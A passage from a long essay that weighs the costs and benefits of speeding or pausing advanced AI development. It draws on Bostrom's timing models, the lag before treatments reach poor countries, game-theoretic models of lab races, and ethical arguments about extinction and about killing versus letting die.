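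The remaining way to count lifespan is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much beyond seventy adds little. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, according to which people who would otherwise die before a normal age should have priority for treatment. But the full cup view is about how much another year is worth to the person who lives it, while the fair innings argument is about fairness between people, so the age that counts as a fair innings would presumably rise if everyone began living to 500.

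If the view is right, the best launch date is much later. Most of the centuries that AI might add would be worth little, although a better quality of life would still count. The old would lose little if the launch failed and gain fewer years if it succeeded. The young would have most of their seventy years at stake, and a prioritarian would give their interests extra weight because they might never reach seventy.

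Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness, failing abilities and the feeling of being a burden. Understandably, few people want more years under those conditions. If a treatment restored youthful health, and friends and family could expect to stay alive too, he sees no reason why a year should lose its value just because someone is over seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients as evidence that old people often want more time even in their present condition.

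Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals. Using a method called the time trade-off, they asked each patient how short a time in excellent health they would accept in place of a year in their current health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health.

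Only about 31 per cent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but about 69 per cent would give up at most one month out of twelve for excellent health. Another 6 per cent would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. When asked the same question a year later, the survivors were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for these patients, mostly spouses or adult children, to guess the answers. About a fifth of them guessed that the patient would give up at least three months more of the year than the patient had said. "There is something more than health that matters a lot," Tsevat said in the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*.

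These answers count against the idea that people over eighty have had enough of life. They don't show that fifty more years would be worth fifty times as much as one, because the patients were asked only about a single year. The sample also left out patients who were too ill or confused to take part. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* reports from five research centres that people who place a high value on prolonging life tend to trade away less of it. The answers therefore reflect attitudes to death as well as the burden of illness.

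Surveys disagree on whether older people are less willing than younger people to give up years of life for better health. In one Dutch survey covered by the review *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, people gave up fewer years the older they were, but another Dutch survey found no significant link with age. Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life*, found that the oldest respondents in British data valued states of ill health lower than younger people did, which means they would give up more time to avoid them. These surveys asked the public to imagine being ill, while Tsevat and colleagues asked patients about their own health.

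The hospital study also creates a problem for Bostrom's argument about the sick. If a year of illness is worth 9.7 months of excellent health on average, then a year of excellent health is only about 1.24 times as valuable as a year of illness. If AI improved quality of life by that factor, someone with 40 years left and a 3 per cent discount rate should wait 9.3 years, compared with 6.7 years if AI doubled it. AI might improve far more than health, but outsiders tend to underestimate how much sick people value their lives. They may also underestimate how much the poor value theirs, in which case the poor have more to lose in a failed launch than Bostrom's argument suggests.

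### What the young would lose, and whom the old care about

One objection to hurrying is that the young have far more life to lose. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, this makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. Someone with 60 years left should accept up to a 96 per cent risk of catastrophe, and someone with 8 years left up to 99 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limits fall to 25 per cent for the younger person and 71 per cent for the older one. Young and old would therefore disagree much more about launching an AI that cured diseases without reversing ageing. The young may also live long enough for ordinary medicine to slow ageing, and a catastrophe would take away that chance.

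Old people may not want the launch date that is best for their own survival, because they care about their children and grandchildren. Bostrom accepts this, but replies that a young person who could safely wait may also want an earlier launch for the sake of a dying parent. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He thinks a prioritarian view slightly favours delay, because giving extra weight to the old also gives extra weight to the younger people they love.

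His reply is fair if a successful launch would give grandparent and grandchild the same 1,400 years, since each would then lose about the same by missing it. If AI would add only ten or twenty years, a grandchild who died in a failed launch would lose far more than a grandparent who died waiting. Their equal affection for each other would then be a reason for more delay.

The reply also doesn't cover people who want the world to carry on after everyone now alive has died. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only care between living people, which leaves out Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. He also doubts that most people think about these choices in terms of their own lifespan and well-being. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 per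 cent or even 1 per cent. That is a guess, but he himself calls the case for racing ahead "abhorrent", even though he is 58 and has perhaps 25 years left. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the formula gives him a wait of a little under six years, which is shorter than the average person's.

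## Would the benefits reach the people in whose name speed is urged?

Medicines don't reach everyone at once, but every calculation so far has given everyone the longer life on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves the questions of who gains, and how, outside the scope of his paper. One reader in the 2023 debate about a moratorium pointed out that the world can already cure many of its worst diseases, yet people still die of them because they can't afford treatment. The cures that AI discovers could be out of reach for the same reason.

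HIV killed 570,000 people last year, according to World Health Organization figures in WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*. UNAIDS (2021), the United Nations AIDS programme, puts the price of good treatment at $75 a year. The Gates Foundation estimates that pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia and meningitis, kills 400,000 children under five each year. Gavi, an international partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, offers them a vaccine against it for at most $3.50 a dose. These two diseases alone kill close to a million people a year, even though a cheap drug or vaccine already exists for each. The figures come from different years, and some of these people would have died even with the drug or the vaccine.

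### How long earlier treatments took

The access lag is the time between a treatment's first use anywhere and when it reaches a given population. Combination therapy made HIV a manageable illness in rich countries from late 1996, but large-scale treatment in poor countries began only around 2003. The drugs cost $10,000 or more per person per year, and UN agencies, academics and major donors argued for spending money on prevention in poor countries instead. In a 2021 speech, the head of UNAIDS put the wait at ten years and said that 12 million people died before prices came down. That is an advocate's count, and the drugs could not have prevented all of those deaths.

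Researchers have made more careful estimates for South Africa. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports that more than 330,000 lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because the country lacked a timely treatment programme. A later model, in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014. It would have prevented 2.20 million, about 480,000 more, if the country had moved swiftly and got most diagnosed people onto the drugs. Price explains only part of the difference, because the first paper attributes the lost lives to the policies of President Thabo Mbeki and his health minister.

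Lowering the price of HIV treatment took deliberate effort. Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day* traces the drop from more than $15,000 a year in 2000 to $140 in 2005. Activists first persuaded drug companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects, which brought the cost down to about $1,000. The rest of the drop came from a hard-fought effort to create a market for generic drugs. Byanyima's *Of 40 Million People Living with HIV today, 32.1 Million are now on Treatment* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of people with HIV now receive treatment.

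Childhood vaccines took even longer to reach poorer countries. The bacterium Haemophilus influenzae type b (Hib) causes meningitis and pneumonia in young children. According to *Vaccine delivery* (Gosnell, Braid and Basnak, 2023), US regulators licensed a Hib vaccine in 1987. The Gambia became the first poorer country to give it to all infants in 1997, and only because the manufacturer donated the doses. Half of low- and middle-income countries had introduced the vaccine by 2008, twenty-one years after the US licence.

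Hib was not unusual. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) tracked four vaccines from their first approval by a strict regulator. After five years, no low-income country had begun using any of them, and after ten years an average of 4 per cent had. These figures record when a country started, so most children waited longer still. Malaria tools spread faster. Ten years after approval or its equivalent, an average of 37 per cent of low-income countries had begun using them, and 70 per cent had begun using the combination drugs that are now the standard treatment. One likely reason is that malaria mainly affects poorer countries, so its tools had to suit patients there from the start.

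The first pneumococcal vaccine, released in 2000, was designed for richer patients. It cost $71 a dose, and Rwanda was the first low-income country to adopt it, about a decade later. Around that time the disease killed more than 440,000 children under five a year, according to the Devex opinion piece *The fight against pneumococcal disease*. A lower price would not have fully solved the problem, because different strains are common in different parts of the world. The Gates Foundation says it took another nine years to produce a vaccine aimed at the strains found in poorer countries. Cures from AI could also suit poorer patients less well if its owners first direct it at the diseases of people who can pay.

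The best recent evidence for optimism is lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months at a time. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reported that it reached Eswatini in November 2025, five months after US regulators approved it for prevention. Its maker, Gilead, had licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before that approval. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia in November 2026 at $40 per person per year, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. Generics normally take five to ten years to reach developing countries, according to allAfrica's *A Historic Year for HIV Prevention. A Dangerous Year for HIV Funding*, but these took about seventeen months.

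Getting the drug to individual people has been slower. In May the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) reported that planned purchases should allow more than 600,000 people in the first ten countries to start the injections in 2026. By the end of November about 189,000 had started. The Global Fund (2026), which finances much of the programme, extended its support to 12 more countries in April. But the original plan was small. It aimed to reach 2 million people by 2028, and UNAIDS modelling suggested this would prevent about 50,000 of a possible 3.8 million infections, according to allAfrica's *Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot Priced At $40* (2025). Donors have since raised the target by a million people. Many countries with high rates of HIV are also outside the licence and can't buy the $40 version.

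Gosnell and colleagues find that delays for vaccines are shrinking, and experts told them that price should no longer be a major barrier to introducing vaccines in low- and middle-income countries. Twenty years is therefore a pessimistic but not absurd guess for the delay of a future cure. A ten-year delay would be shorter than the Hib vaccine's but longer than lenacapavir's.

### What a late cure does to the bargain

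The rule for launching now or never can show how much an access lag matters. Someone with 40 years left, who would have 60 after a successful launch, should accept up to a 33 per cent risk of dying in it. If the treatment reaches her twenty years late, she has to live that long to benefit. At the constant death rate in Bostrom's model, 61 per cent of people in her position would. Her life expectancy after a successful launch is then

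40 + 0.61 × 20 ≈ 52 years

rather than 60. The highest risk she should accept is 1 − 40/52, or about 23 per cent. If the treatment never reaches her, she should accept no risk at all, because the launch could kill her but could not help her.

If people have an average of R years left and the treatment arrives L years late, the share who live to receive it is e^(−L/R). The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for several people and lags.

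| Years left, and what success offers | No lag | 10 years late | 20 years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 left, 20 more | 25% | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| 40 left, 20 more | 33% | 28% | 23% | 0% |
| 8 left, 20 more | 71% | 42% | 17% | 0% |
| 40 left, 1,400 in total | 97% | 96% | 95% | 0% |
| 40 left, 1,400 in total, 3% discount rate | 44% | 31% | 21% | 0% |

The person with 8 years left loses most from a lag. If the treatment came at once, she should accept far more risk than the younger people who would also gain 20 years. If it comes twenty years late, she should accept less risk than a person with 60 years left, because she has only an 8 per cent chance of living to receive it. The case for hurrying on behalf of the sick is therefore weakest for those who are both sick and poor, unless someone makes sure the treatment reaches them quickly.

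The contrast is sharper with real death rates. A thirty-year-old has around a nine-in-ten chance of living another twenty years, so the same lag would lower her limit only from 33 per cent to about 31. A woman in her early eighties has almost no chance of living that long, so her limit would fall to a few per cent.

Radical life extension changes the result. If success brings 1,400 years of life, a twenty-year wait lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 per cent to 95, because even a 61 per cent chance of living for centuries is worth far more than an ordinary lifespan. But this holds only for someone who values distant years as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the same wait lowers the acceptable risk from 44 per cent to 21.

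The charge that caution sacrifices the poor is therefore convincing only if access is fair or AI extends life radically, and someone who favors speed would want both. If AI would add only ten or twenty years of healthy life and poor countries would get the treatments decades late, many people there would bear nearly the full risk for a small chance of a modest benefit. Even radical life extension would help them only if the treatment eventually reached them.

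An access lag also affects how long people should want to wait before a launch. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the effect of a twenty-year lag depends on how much life success brings. If it brings 1,400 years of life, the lag lengthens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.5. If it brings 20 extra years, the lag lengthens the best wait from 19.5 years to almost 23.

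A pause could still harm people in poor countries. If AI would produce a cure in 2040 and poor countries would get it in 2060, a one-year pause would probably push both dates back a year. In poor countries, the delay would then harm people who die of the disease between 2060 and 2061, many of whom may be healthy today.

Poor countries would also get the cure a year earlier if the lag were a year shorter, without anyone having to launch a more dangerous system. Companies can license drugs early, as Gilead did with lenacapavir. Advocates of speed who worry about the global poor therefore have a strong reason to press for such agreements before the cures exist. So do advocates of slowing, since a pause would not delay cures for poor countries if the lag shrank by the length of the pause.

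### Could cheap expertise spread faster?

The history of drugs may be a poor guide to AI, because software costs little to copy. A model that gives good medical advice in one country can give it in another without a new factory. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve if things go well, Amodei points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. He also expects AI to plan disease eradication campaigns and supply chains better than people do, and to invent treatments that are easier to deliver. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much simpler to distribute than a drug patients need every time they fall ill.

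The HIV campaign offers some support for this. Malawi had about a hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so programmes there and in other African countries trained nurses and other health workers to take over much of the doctors' work. Randomised trials later confirmed that this worked. A lack of expertise had held treatment back, and an AI that helps nurses diagnose patients or choose drugs could ease a similar shortage elsewhere. But the nurses also needed pills, which foreign donors largely paid for, and donors can withdraw. International funding for HIV fell just as lenacapavir was arriving. A modelling study estimates that the cuts could cause up to 2.9 million extra deaths by 2030, according to allAfrica.

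Amodei is more cautious about the benefits to poor countries than the case for speed usually requires. He is most optimistic about health, where he thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He suggests that a good goal would be for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today. He calls for a huge effort from charities, governments and AI companies to achieve this, and doesn't suggest it will happen by itself.

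Even this hopeful guess leaves a large gap when the gain in lifespan is modest. Suppose a person with 40 years left would get only half of the 20 extra years, and get them ten years late. The highest risk she should accept would fall from 33 per cent to 16 per cent. If the other half arrived ten years after the first, that limit would be about 26 per cent.

Amodei is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa's income per person, which he gives as about $2,000, would then reach China's level in five to ten years. Five years looks too short. At 20 per cent a year, $2,000 would grow to only about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level when he wrote. Population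 growth would lower both figures.

He himself gives several reasons for doubt. Corruption and weak institutions could block good plans, governments may not want to follow an AI's economic advice, and some people may refuse treatments they distrust. Automation could also make growth harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. The research group Rethink Priorities asks a similar question about three kinds of obstacle to development: geography, institutions and trade. Cheap expertise seems most useful against geographical problems such as tropical disease and poor soil. It is less obviously useful where a ruling elite profits from bad institutions, since that elite may already know what would help the country and prefer not to do it.

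These are the guesses of a man who runs an AI company, and nobody has tested them against a technology as powerful as the one he describes. But they don't support a confident claim that speed is what the poor need most. He describes a large benefit that depends on political effort, some of which could start before the technology arrives.

### What would a pause really hold up?

A pause in building more capable AI would not stop shipments of HIV drugs or remove vaccines from clinics. It need not switch off today's AI models either, so health workers who already use them could continue. Deaths that existing remedies could prevent count as harm from a pause only to the extent that better AI would have got those remedies to people sooner. Amodei expects better AI to help a lot with that, but money and political will could achieve much of the same.

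The benefits that would clearly come later are new discoveries, such as treatments for Alzheimer's disease or ageing. How strong the charge is for these discoveries depends on which kind of AI would make them.

Some people who favour caution propose to slow only the most general systems and exempt medical tools. In the 2023 debate, one of them argued that the danger came from large language models, while progress in medicine, robotics and self-driving vehicles came from other kinds of AI, so most of the benefits could still arrive on schedule. If exempt tools delivered 40 per cent of the life-saving benefits on time, a year's pause would delay only the other 60 per cent. To break even, the pause would then have to reduce extinction risk by 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.75.

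Exempting specialised AI could also make a long pause more attractive. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI might produce a breakthrough against ageing that would let people wait longer for a safer launch, although clinical trials and worldwide distribution would slow its effect.

The main objection is that general AI may be the most useful kind for medicine. The person who proposed the exemption conceded that a language model might automate medical research. The promise of hundreds of millions of AI researchers depends on systems that can think of new ideas, design experiments, build new technologies and deal with bureaucracies. A program that only predicts the shape of proteins can't do all that. So an exemption for narrow tools would protect some progress against particular diseases, but probably much less of the sudden leap in medicine that makes speed seem urgent.

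Narrow tools can be dangerous too. Another participant in the same debate worried that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation, even if it could do nothing else. An exemption for medical tools would need to cover only the safe ones, and somebody would have to decide which those are. In a 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a researcher on health and human rights argued against leaving such judgments to AI companies. She recalled that countries assessed their own readiness for a pandemic before Covid-19, and that the United States and Britain gave themselves high marks but then did very badly.

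Regulators could instead exempt medical uses of a general system. A company might keep a powerful model away from the public and let approved laboratories use it to look for drugs. Bostrom mentions medical applications of AGI that would not require its full deployment. Such an exemption would save more of the scientific benefit than one for narrow tools, but the model would still have to run. In Gan's account of the last months before superintelligence, running the most advanced systems is a large part of the danger.

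## Who bears the risk of going faster?

If an AI launch killed everyone, it would also kill the patients waiting for its cures. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* to answer the objection that people will die if AI is delayed. He writes that this would be true, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people".

He also denies that the choice is "now or never", because he and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after taking the time to do it properly. Meanwhile, they argue, the sick have better options than a rushed launch. Researchers can continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI. People who would die before treatments arrive can arrange to have their brains preserved after death, in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

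Whether those options are better depends on how dangerous the launch is. For a patient with two years to live, an immediate launch with a 99 per cent risk offers a 1 per cent chance of a cure, so almost any alternative looks better. At a 10 per cent risk, the alternatives together would have to offer her roughly a 90 per cent chance to match it, and nobody has revived a preserved brain.

For the whole population, the only loss from a year's delay is the lives that an earlier launch would have saved. That is at most about 3 million lives if the risk is 95 per cent, and at most about 59 million if it is 5 per cent.

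In Bostrom's timing formula, even a 50 per cent risk doesn't justify waiting if further work would hardly reduce it. So Yudkowsky's reply needs two premises, that the danger is great now and that time would reduce it. He calls it madness to agree that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still want to take the gamble. He accepts that someone who doesn't believe in the danger has a different disagreement with him.

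### Catastrophes short of extinction

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, although the young would lose more years. Smaller catastrophes would probably hurt poor countries more. AI might help someone engineer a pandemic or shut down a power grid, or it might put millions out of work within months. Spare hospital beds, household savings and government borrowing all help people survive such shocks, and poor countries have less of each. The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how uneven a global shock can be.

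*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 14.83 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal times. *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics* gives World Health Organization figures of 7.87 million excess deaths for lower-middle-income countries (a group that includes India), 4.24 million for upper-middle-income countries, 2.16 million for high-income countries and 0.64 million for low-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries had about 53 per cent of the deaths and roughly 43 per cent of the world's people. Low-income countries had about 4 per cent of the deaths, less than their share of the population.

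Other estimates are also mixed. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* combined studies of 79 countries and found about 136 excess deaths per 100,000 people in developing countries and 68 in developed ones, although rates varied widely between individual countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* found the highest rate, about 270 per 100,000, in central and eastern Europe and central Asia combined, followed by 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The rate in high-income countries was 90.

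Age explains part of this. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used age, sex and existing illnesses to predict the share of infected people who would die. The predictions ranged from 0.11 per cent in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 per cent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. Ghisolfi and colleagues warned that the figures for poorer regions were lower limits, because they started from death rates in countries with advanced health systems. The true African toll is also uncertain, since only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had national monthly death records.

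Covid mostly killed old people, so having a young population protected many poor countries. An engineered disease might kill young people too. These countries would then lose that protection, and more people would die because their health systems are weak.

The loss of income followed poverty more closely. Malpass (2022), then president of the World Bank, wrote in *Foreword to the Poverty and Shared Prosperity Report* that the poorest 40 per cent of the world's people lost twice as much income as the richest 20 per cent. The World Bank's *Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2022* (2022) found that government taxes and spending offset the effect on poverty in many rich countries, but barely a quarter of it in low-income and lower-middle-income ones. If AI destroyed jobs abruptly, office workers in rich countries might well lose theirs first, and an attack on computer networks might also do the most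 damage there at first. But rich countries would be better able to support the people affected and repair the damage.

Measured by deaths alone, though, this inequality is small next to the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 4 per cent of people in poor countries and 2 per cent in rich ones. Such a disaster would be ten to twenty times as deadly as Covid. The chance of it adds 0.4 percentage points to a poor person's risk of death and 0.2 to a rich person's. One more percentage point of extinction risk would add more than that to both. The unequal burden therefore matters most to people who think extinction is very unlikely but expect serious accidents or attacks.

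### The winner's prize and everyone's risk

The first company to build superintelligence could become enormously rich, and its home country could gain power over all others. People in other countries would face the same risk of extinction but gain only what eventually reached them. Because the leading developers would collect much of the gain and bear little of the total loss, they have a reason to go faster than is best for everyone.

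Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing labs into the takeoff model that gave the value of a month's pause. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. More research gets the lab to the finish sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. Each lab tries to maximize

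e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs. The second term reduces the value of finishing late, where T is the number of months the lab takes and r is a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. The third term is the business plus the prize, Π, multiplied by the lab's chance p of winning it. If the three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a lab that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55 per cent chance.

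Suppose first that a common rule slows all three labs by a month. Their chances of winning stay the same, and they lose only 0.25 per cent from waiting a month. The labs should therefore jointly accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

A lab that decides for itself needs a much larger reduction. It would lose ground to its rivals by slowing down, and it counts the danger to its own stake but not the danger to the other two. It slows down only if a month's delay is worth at least

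Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds, and π, which Gan sets at half, is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The result is 33 times the figure under a common rule. Nearly all the difference comes from the prize term, although each lab's disregard for its rivals' losses gives the prize more weight.

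| How the labs set their pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Each decides alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

One cautious lab can't reduce the risk much by itself. If it slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety also helps less than one might expect, because the labs respond by racing harder. The risk is still about 54 per cent.

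Gan doesn't offer these numbers as forecasts, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether real competition is that strong. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk, a common rule would cut it to 3.8 per cent. If the risk from racing were below about 12 per cent, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though a rushed takeoff should be more dangerous than average. The benefit of slowing also depends on the labs learning about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, even the common rule would not slow them.

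This calculation leaves out everyone outside the labs, including the public who would die in a catastrophe and the patients who would die waiting. Including them still favours the common rule. By a crude estimate, the rule's extra 51 months of delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 3 percentage points to break even, and they cut it by 69. In the 25 per cent case, the formula gives a delay of about 30 months, which would have to cut the risk by about 2 points and cuts it by 21.

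Even a seriously ill patient might prefer the slower path. Suppose she has 8 years left at month 18, when the race would end. She has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the race, but under the common rule she has about a 55 per cent chance of living until the AI arrives and surviving it. If racing carries only a 25 per cent risk, her chances are 75 per cent with the race and about 70 per cent with the rule. She should then slightly prefer the race, even though the rule saves far more people overall.

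### When the danger drops out of the calculation

In Gan's model the danger slows each lab down, but not enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that between two rivals it may have no effect at all. The first to deploy its AI gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe (in Gan's formula it was the prize's share), V is the AI's value and S is the loser's share. D is each side's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second.

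Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe, and a safe AI is worth 10 to the side that deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 1, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. Going first has an expected payoff of −46 and going second −50, so going first is better by 4. If each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the expected payoffs are −496 and −500, and going first is still better by 4. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

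Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race, because each side may think its rival's AI is more likely than its own to kill everyone. If each side gives its own AI a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50, the advantage of going first rises from 4 to 15 when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and to 105 when it counts as a loss of 1,000.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway and just as soon, so restraint can't lower the chance of catastrophe. That assumption might hold in the last days of a close race between two companies or states, but it seems to fit the preceding years less well, when each developer's own pace affects how much danger everyone faces.

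*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which one firm's decision to stop can influence its rival. Each firm keeps going whatever the other does if the danger is low compared with the profits, but if the danger is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other does too. If they can immediately see each other stop and trust each other to act rationally, the race ends at a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Remarks at Davos in January 2026 are consistent with this model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, and replied "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

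A smaller prize would also weaken the incentive to race. In Tan's model, the closer the loser's share gets to half, the more the AI has to be worth before anyone rushes to deploy it. In Gan's, reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 49 per cent. If companies had to give much of their winnings to poor countries, they would have less reason to race, and more of the gain would go to people who already share the danger.

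### Is extinction worse than eight billion deaths?

The break-even sum treats extinction as about eight billion deaths. On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives that could be by supposing that people might one day settle our local supercluster of galaxies, with about ten billion people around an average star. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

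Bostrom concludes that this argument favors lowering the risk of extinction over going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the future on average, which he says is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that basis, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points when only living people count.

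The obvious objection is that this case for delay depends on people who may never exist. At today's death rate, around 620 trillion people would die during those ten million years, many of them from diseases that AI could have cured. These real people would have grounds for complaint, while someone who is never conceived has none. A defender can reply that future people matter in other decisions, since it would be wrong to bury waste that poisons children born in two hundred years. But those children will exist and be harmed. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and it's much less clear that this wrongs them.

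A utilitarian can also doubt whether AI would destroy all the value of the future. An asteroid might leave no intelligent life behind, but AIs that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious and lived well, much of the value in Bostrom's sum might survive. Others reply that AIs may feel nothing, or care about none of the things that make human life worthwhile. Nobody knows how much of the value would survive, and the ten-million-year figure depends on it.

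The case for delay can also rest on the interests of people alive today. In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view. If living people have no real chance of reaching the distant future, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. If they might live long enough to enjoy that future, they have much more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age first, so supporters of this view have to balance safety against speed. Even on this view, extinction may be somewhat worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also ends the families, work and traditions that people hoped would outlive them.

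Intermediate positions are also possible. Suppose that, without extinction, there would be a hundred future people for every person alive now, and that each counts for one per cent of a living person. Extinction is then twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and the break-even figure for a year's delay falls from 0.75 points to about 0.37. Someone who gives future people that much weight would accept longer delays than Bostrom's 2026 models suggest, but nothing close to ten million years.

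### Does worrying about extinction neglect present injustice?

In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that emphasizing extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, especially to disadvantaged people. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also note that people in poor countries are often missing from the data that developers use. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generates none.

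Jecker and colleagues are also suspicious of the people warning about extinction. Technology companies profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate on its ethics. The effective altruists who argue on behalf of all future humanity are mostly young, white, educated men from rich countries. Jecker and colleagues also think that AI is at least as likely to bring great benefits as to cause extinction, and that slowing or stopping development could deprive people of those benefits. They still want the risk of extinction taken seriously, alongside AI's other problems.

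Their objection is strongest against an argument that relies on distant generations. Someone who would let a poor patient die for the sake of people millions of years from now can't plausibly claim to be acting for the poor. The objection is weaker against concern for people alive today. Preventing a catastrophe is partly a matter of justice for people alive now, because it would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else. A smaller catastrophe could easily hurt them more than others, as the loss of income during Covid did.

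It is also unclear how much the fear of extinction distracts from other problems. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which most were worried about immediate problems such as bias and fraud, which suggests that those worries had not disappeared. Even if great benefits are as likely as extinction, how fast to go also depends on how good or bad each would be, who would receive the benefits and whether they would still come after a delay.

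Jecker and colleagues suggest that the debate should draw on African ideas of solidarity, which may condemn sacrificing one member of a community to help many others. That principle could apply to a patient who dies because governments delayed a cure to protect everyone else. It could also apply to a healthy farmer in Malawi whose life a company in California risks to cure other people.

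## Does slowing AI harm the sick, or only fail to help them?

Andreessen equates slowing AI with murder, but most people would call it at most a failure to save lives, and they think the difference matters. According to James Rachels's *Killing and letting die* (2001), people who give nothing to famine relief may feel a little guilty, but they don't consider themselves murderers. The law makes a similar distinction. As Abraham and Kendrick (2023) explain, a careless driver who hits a pedestrian is liable for the injury, while a bystander who fails to rescue the pedestrian usually is not.

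The distinction between killing and letting die could change the break-even calculation, which treats a death from waiting and a death in a catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose causing one death is as hard to justify as allowing five. If a failed launch counts as killing and delay only as letting die, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts extinction risk by 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.75. If delay counts as killing too, the figure goes back to 0.75. Philosophers who defend the distinction haven't agreed on a ratio, so five to one is only an illustration.

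### Does the disease do the killing?

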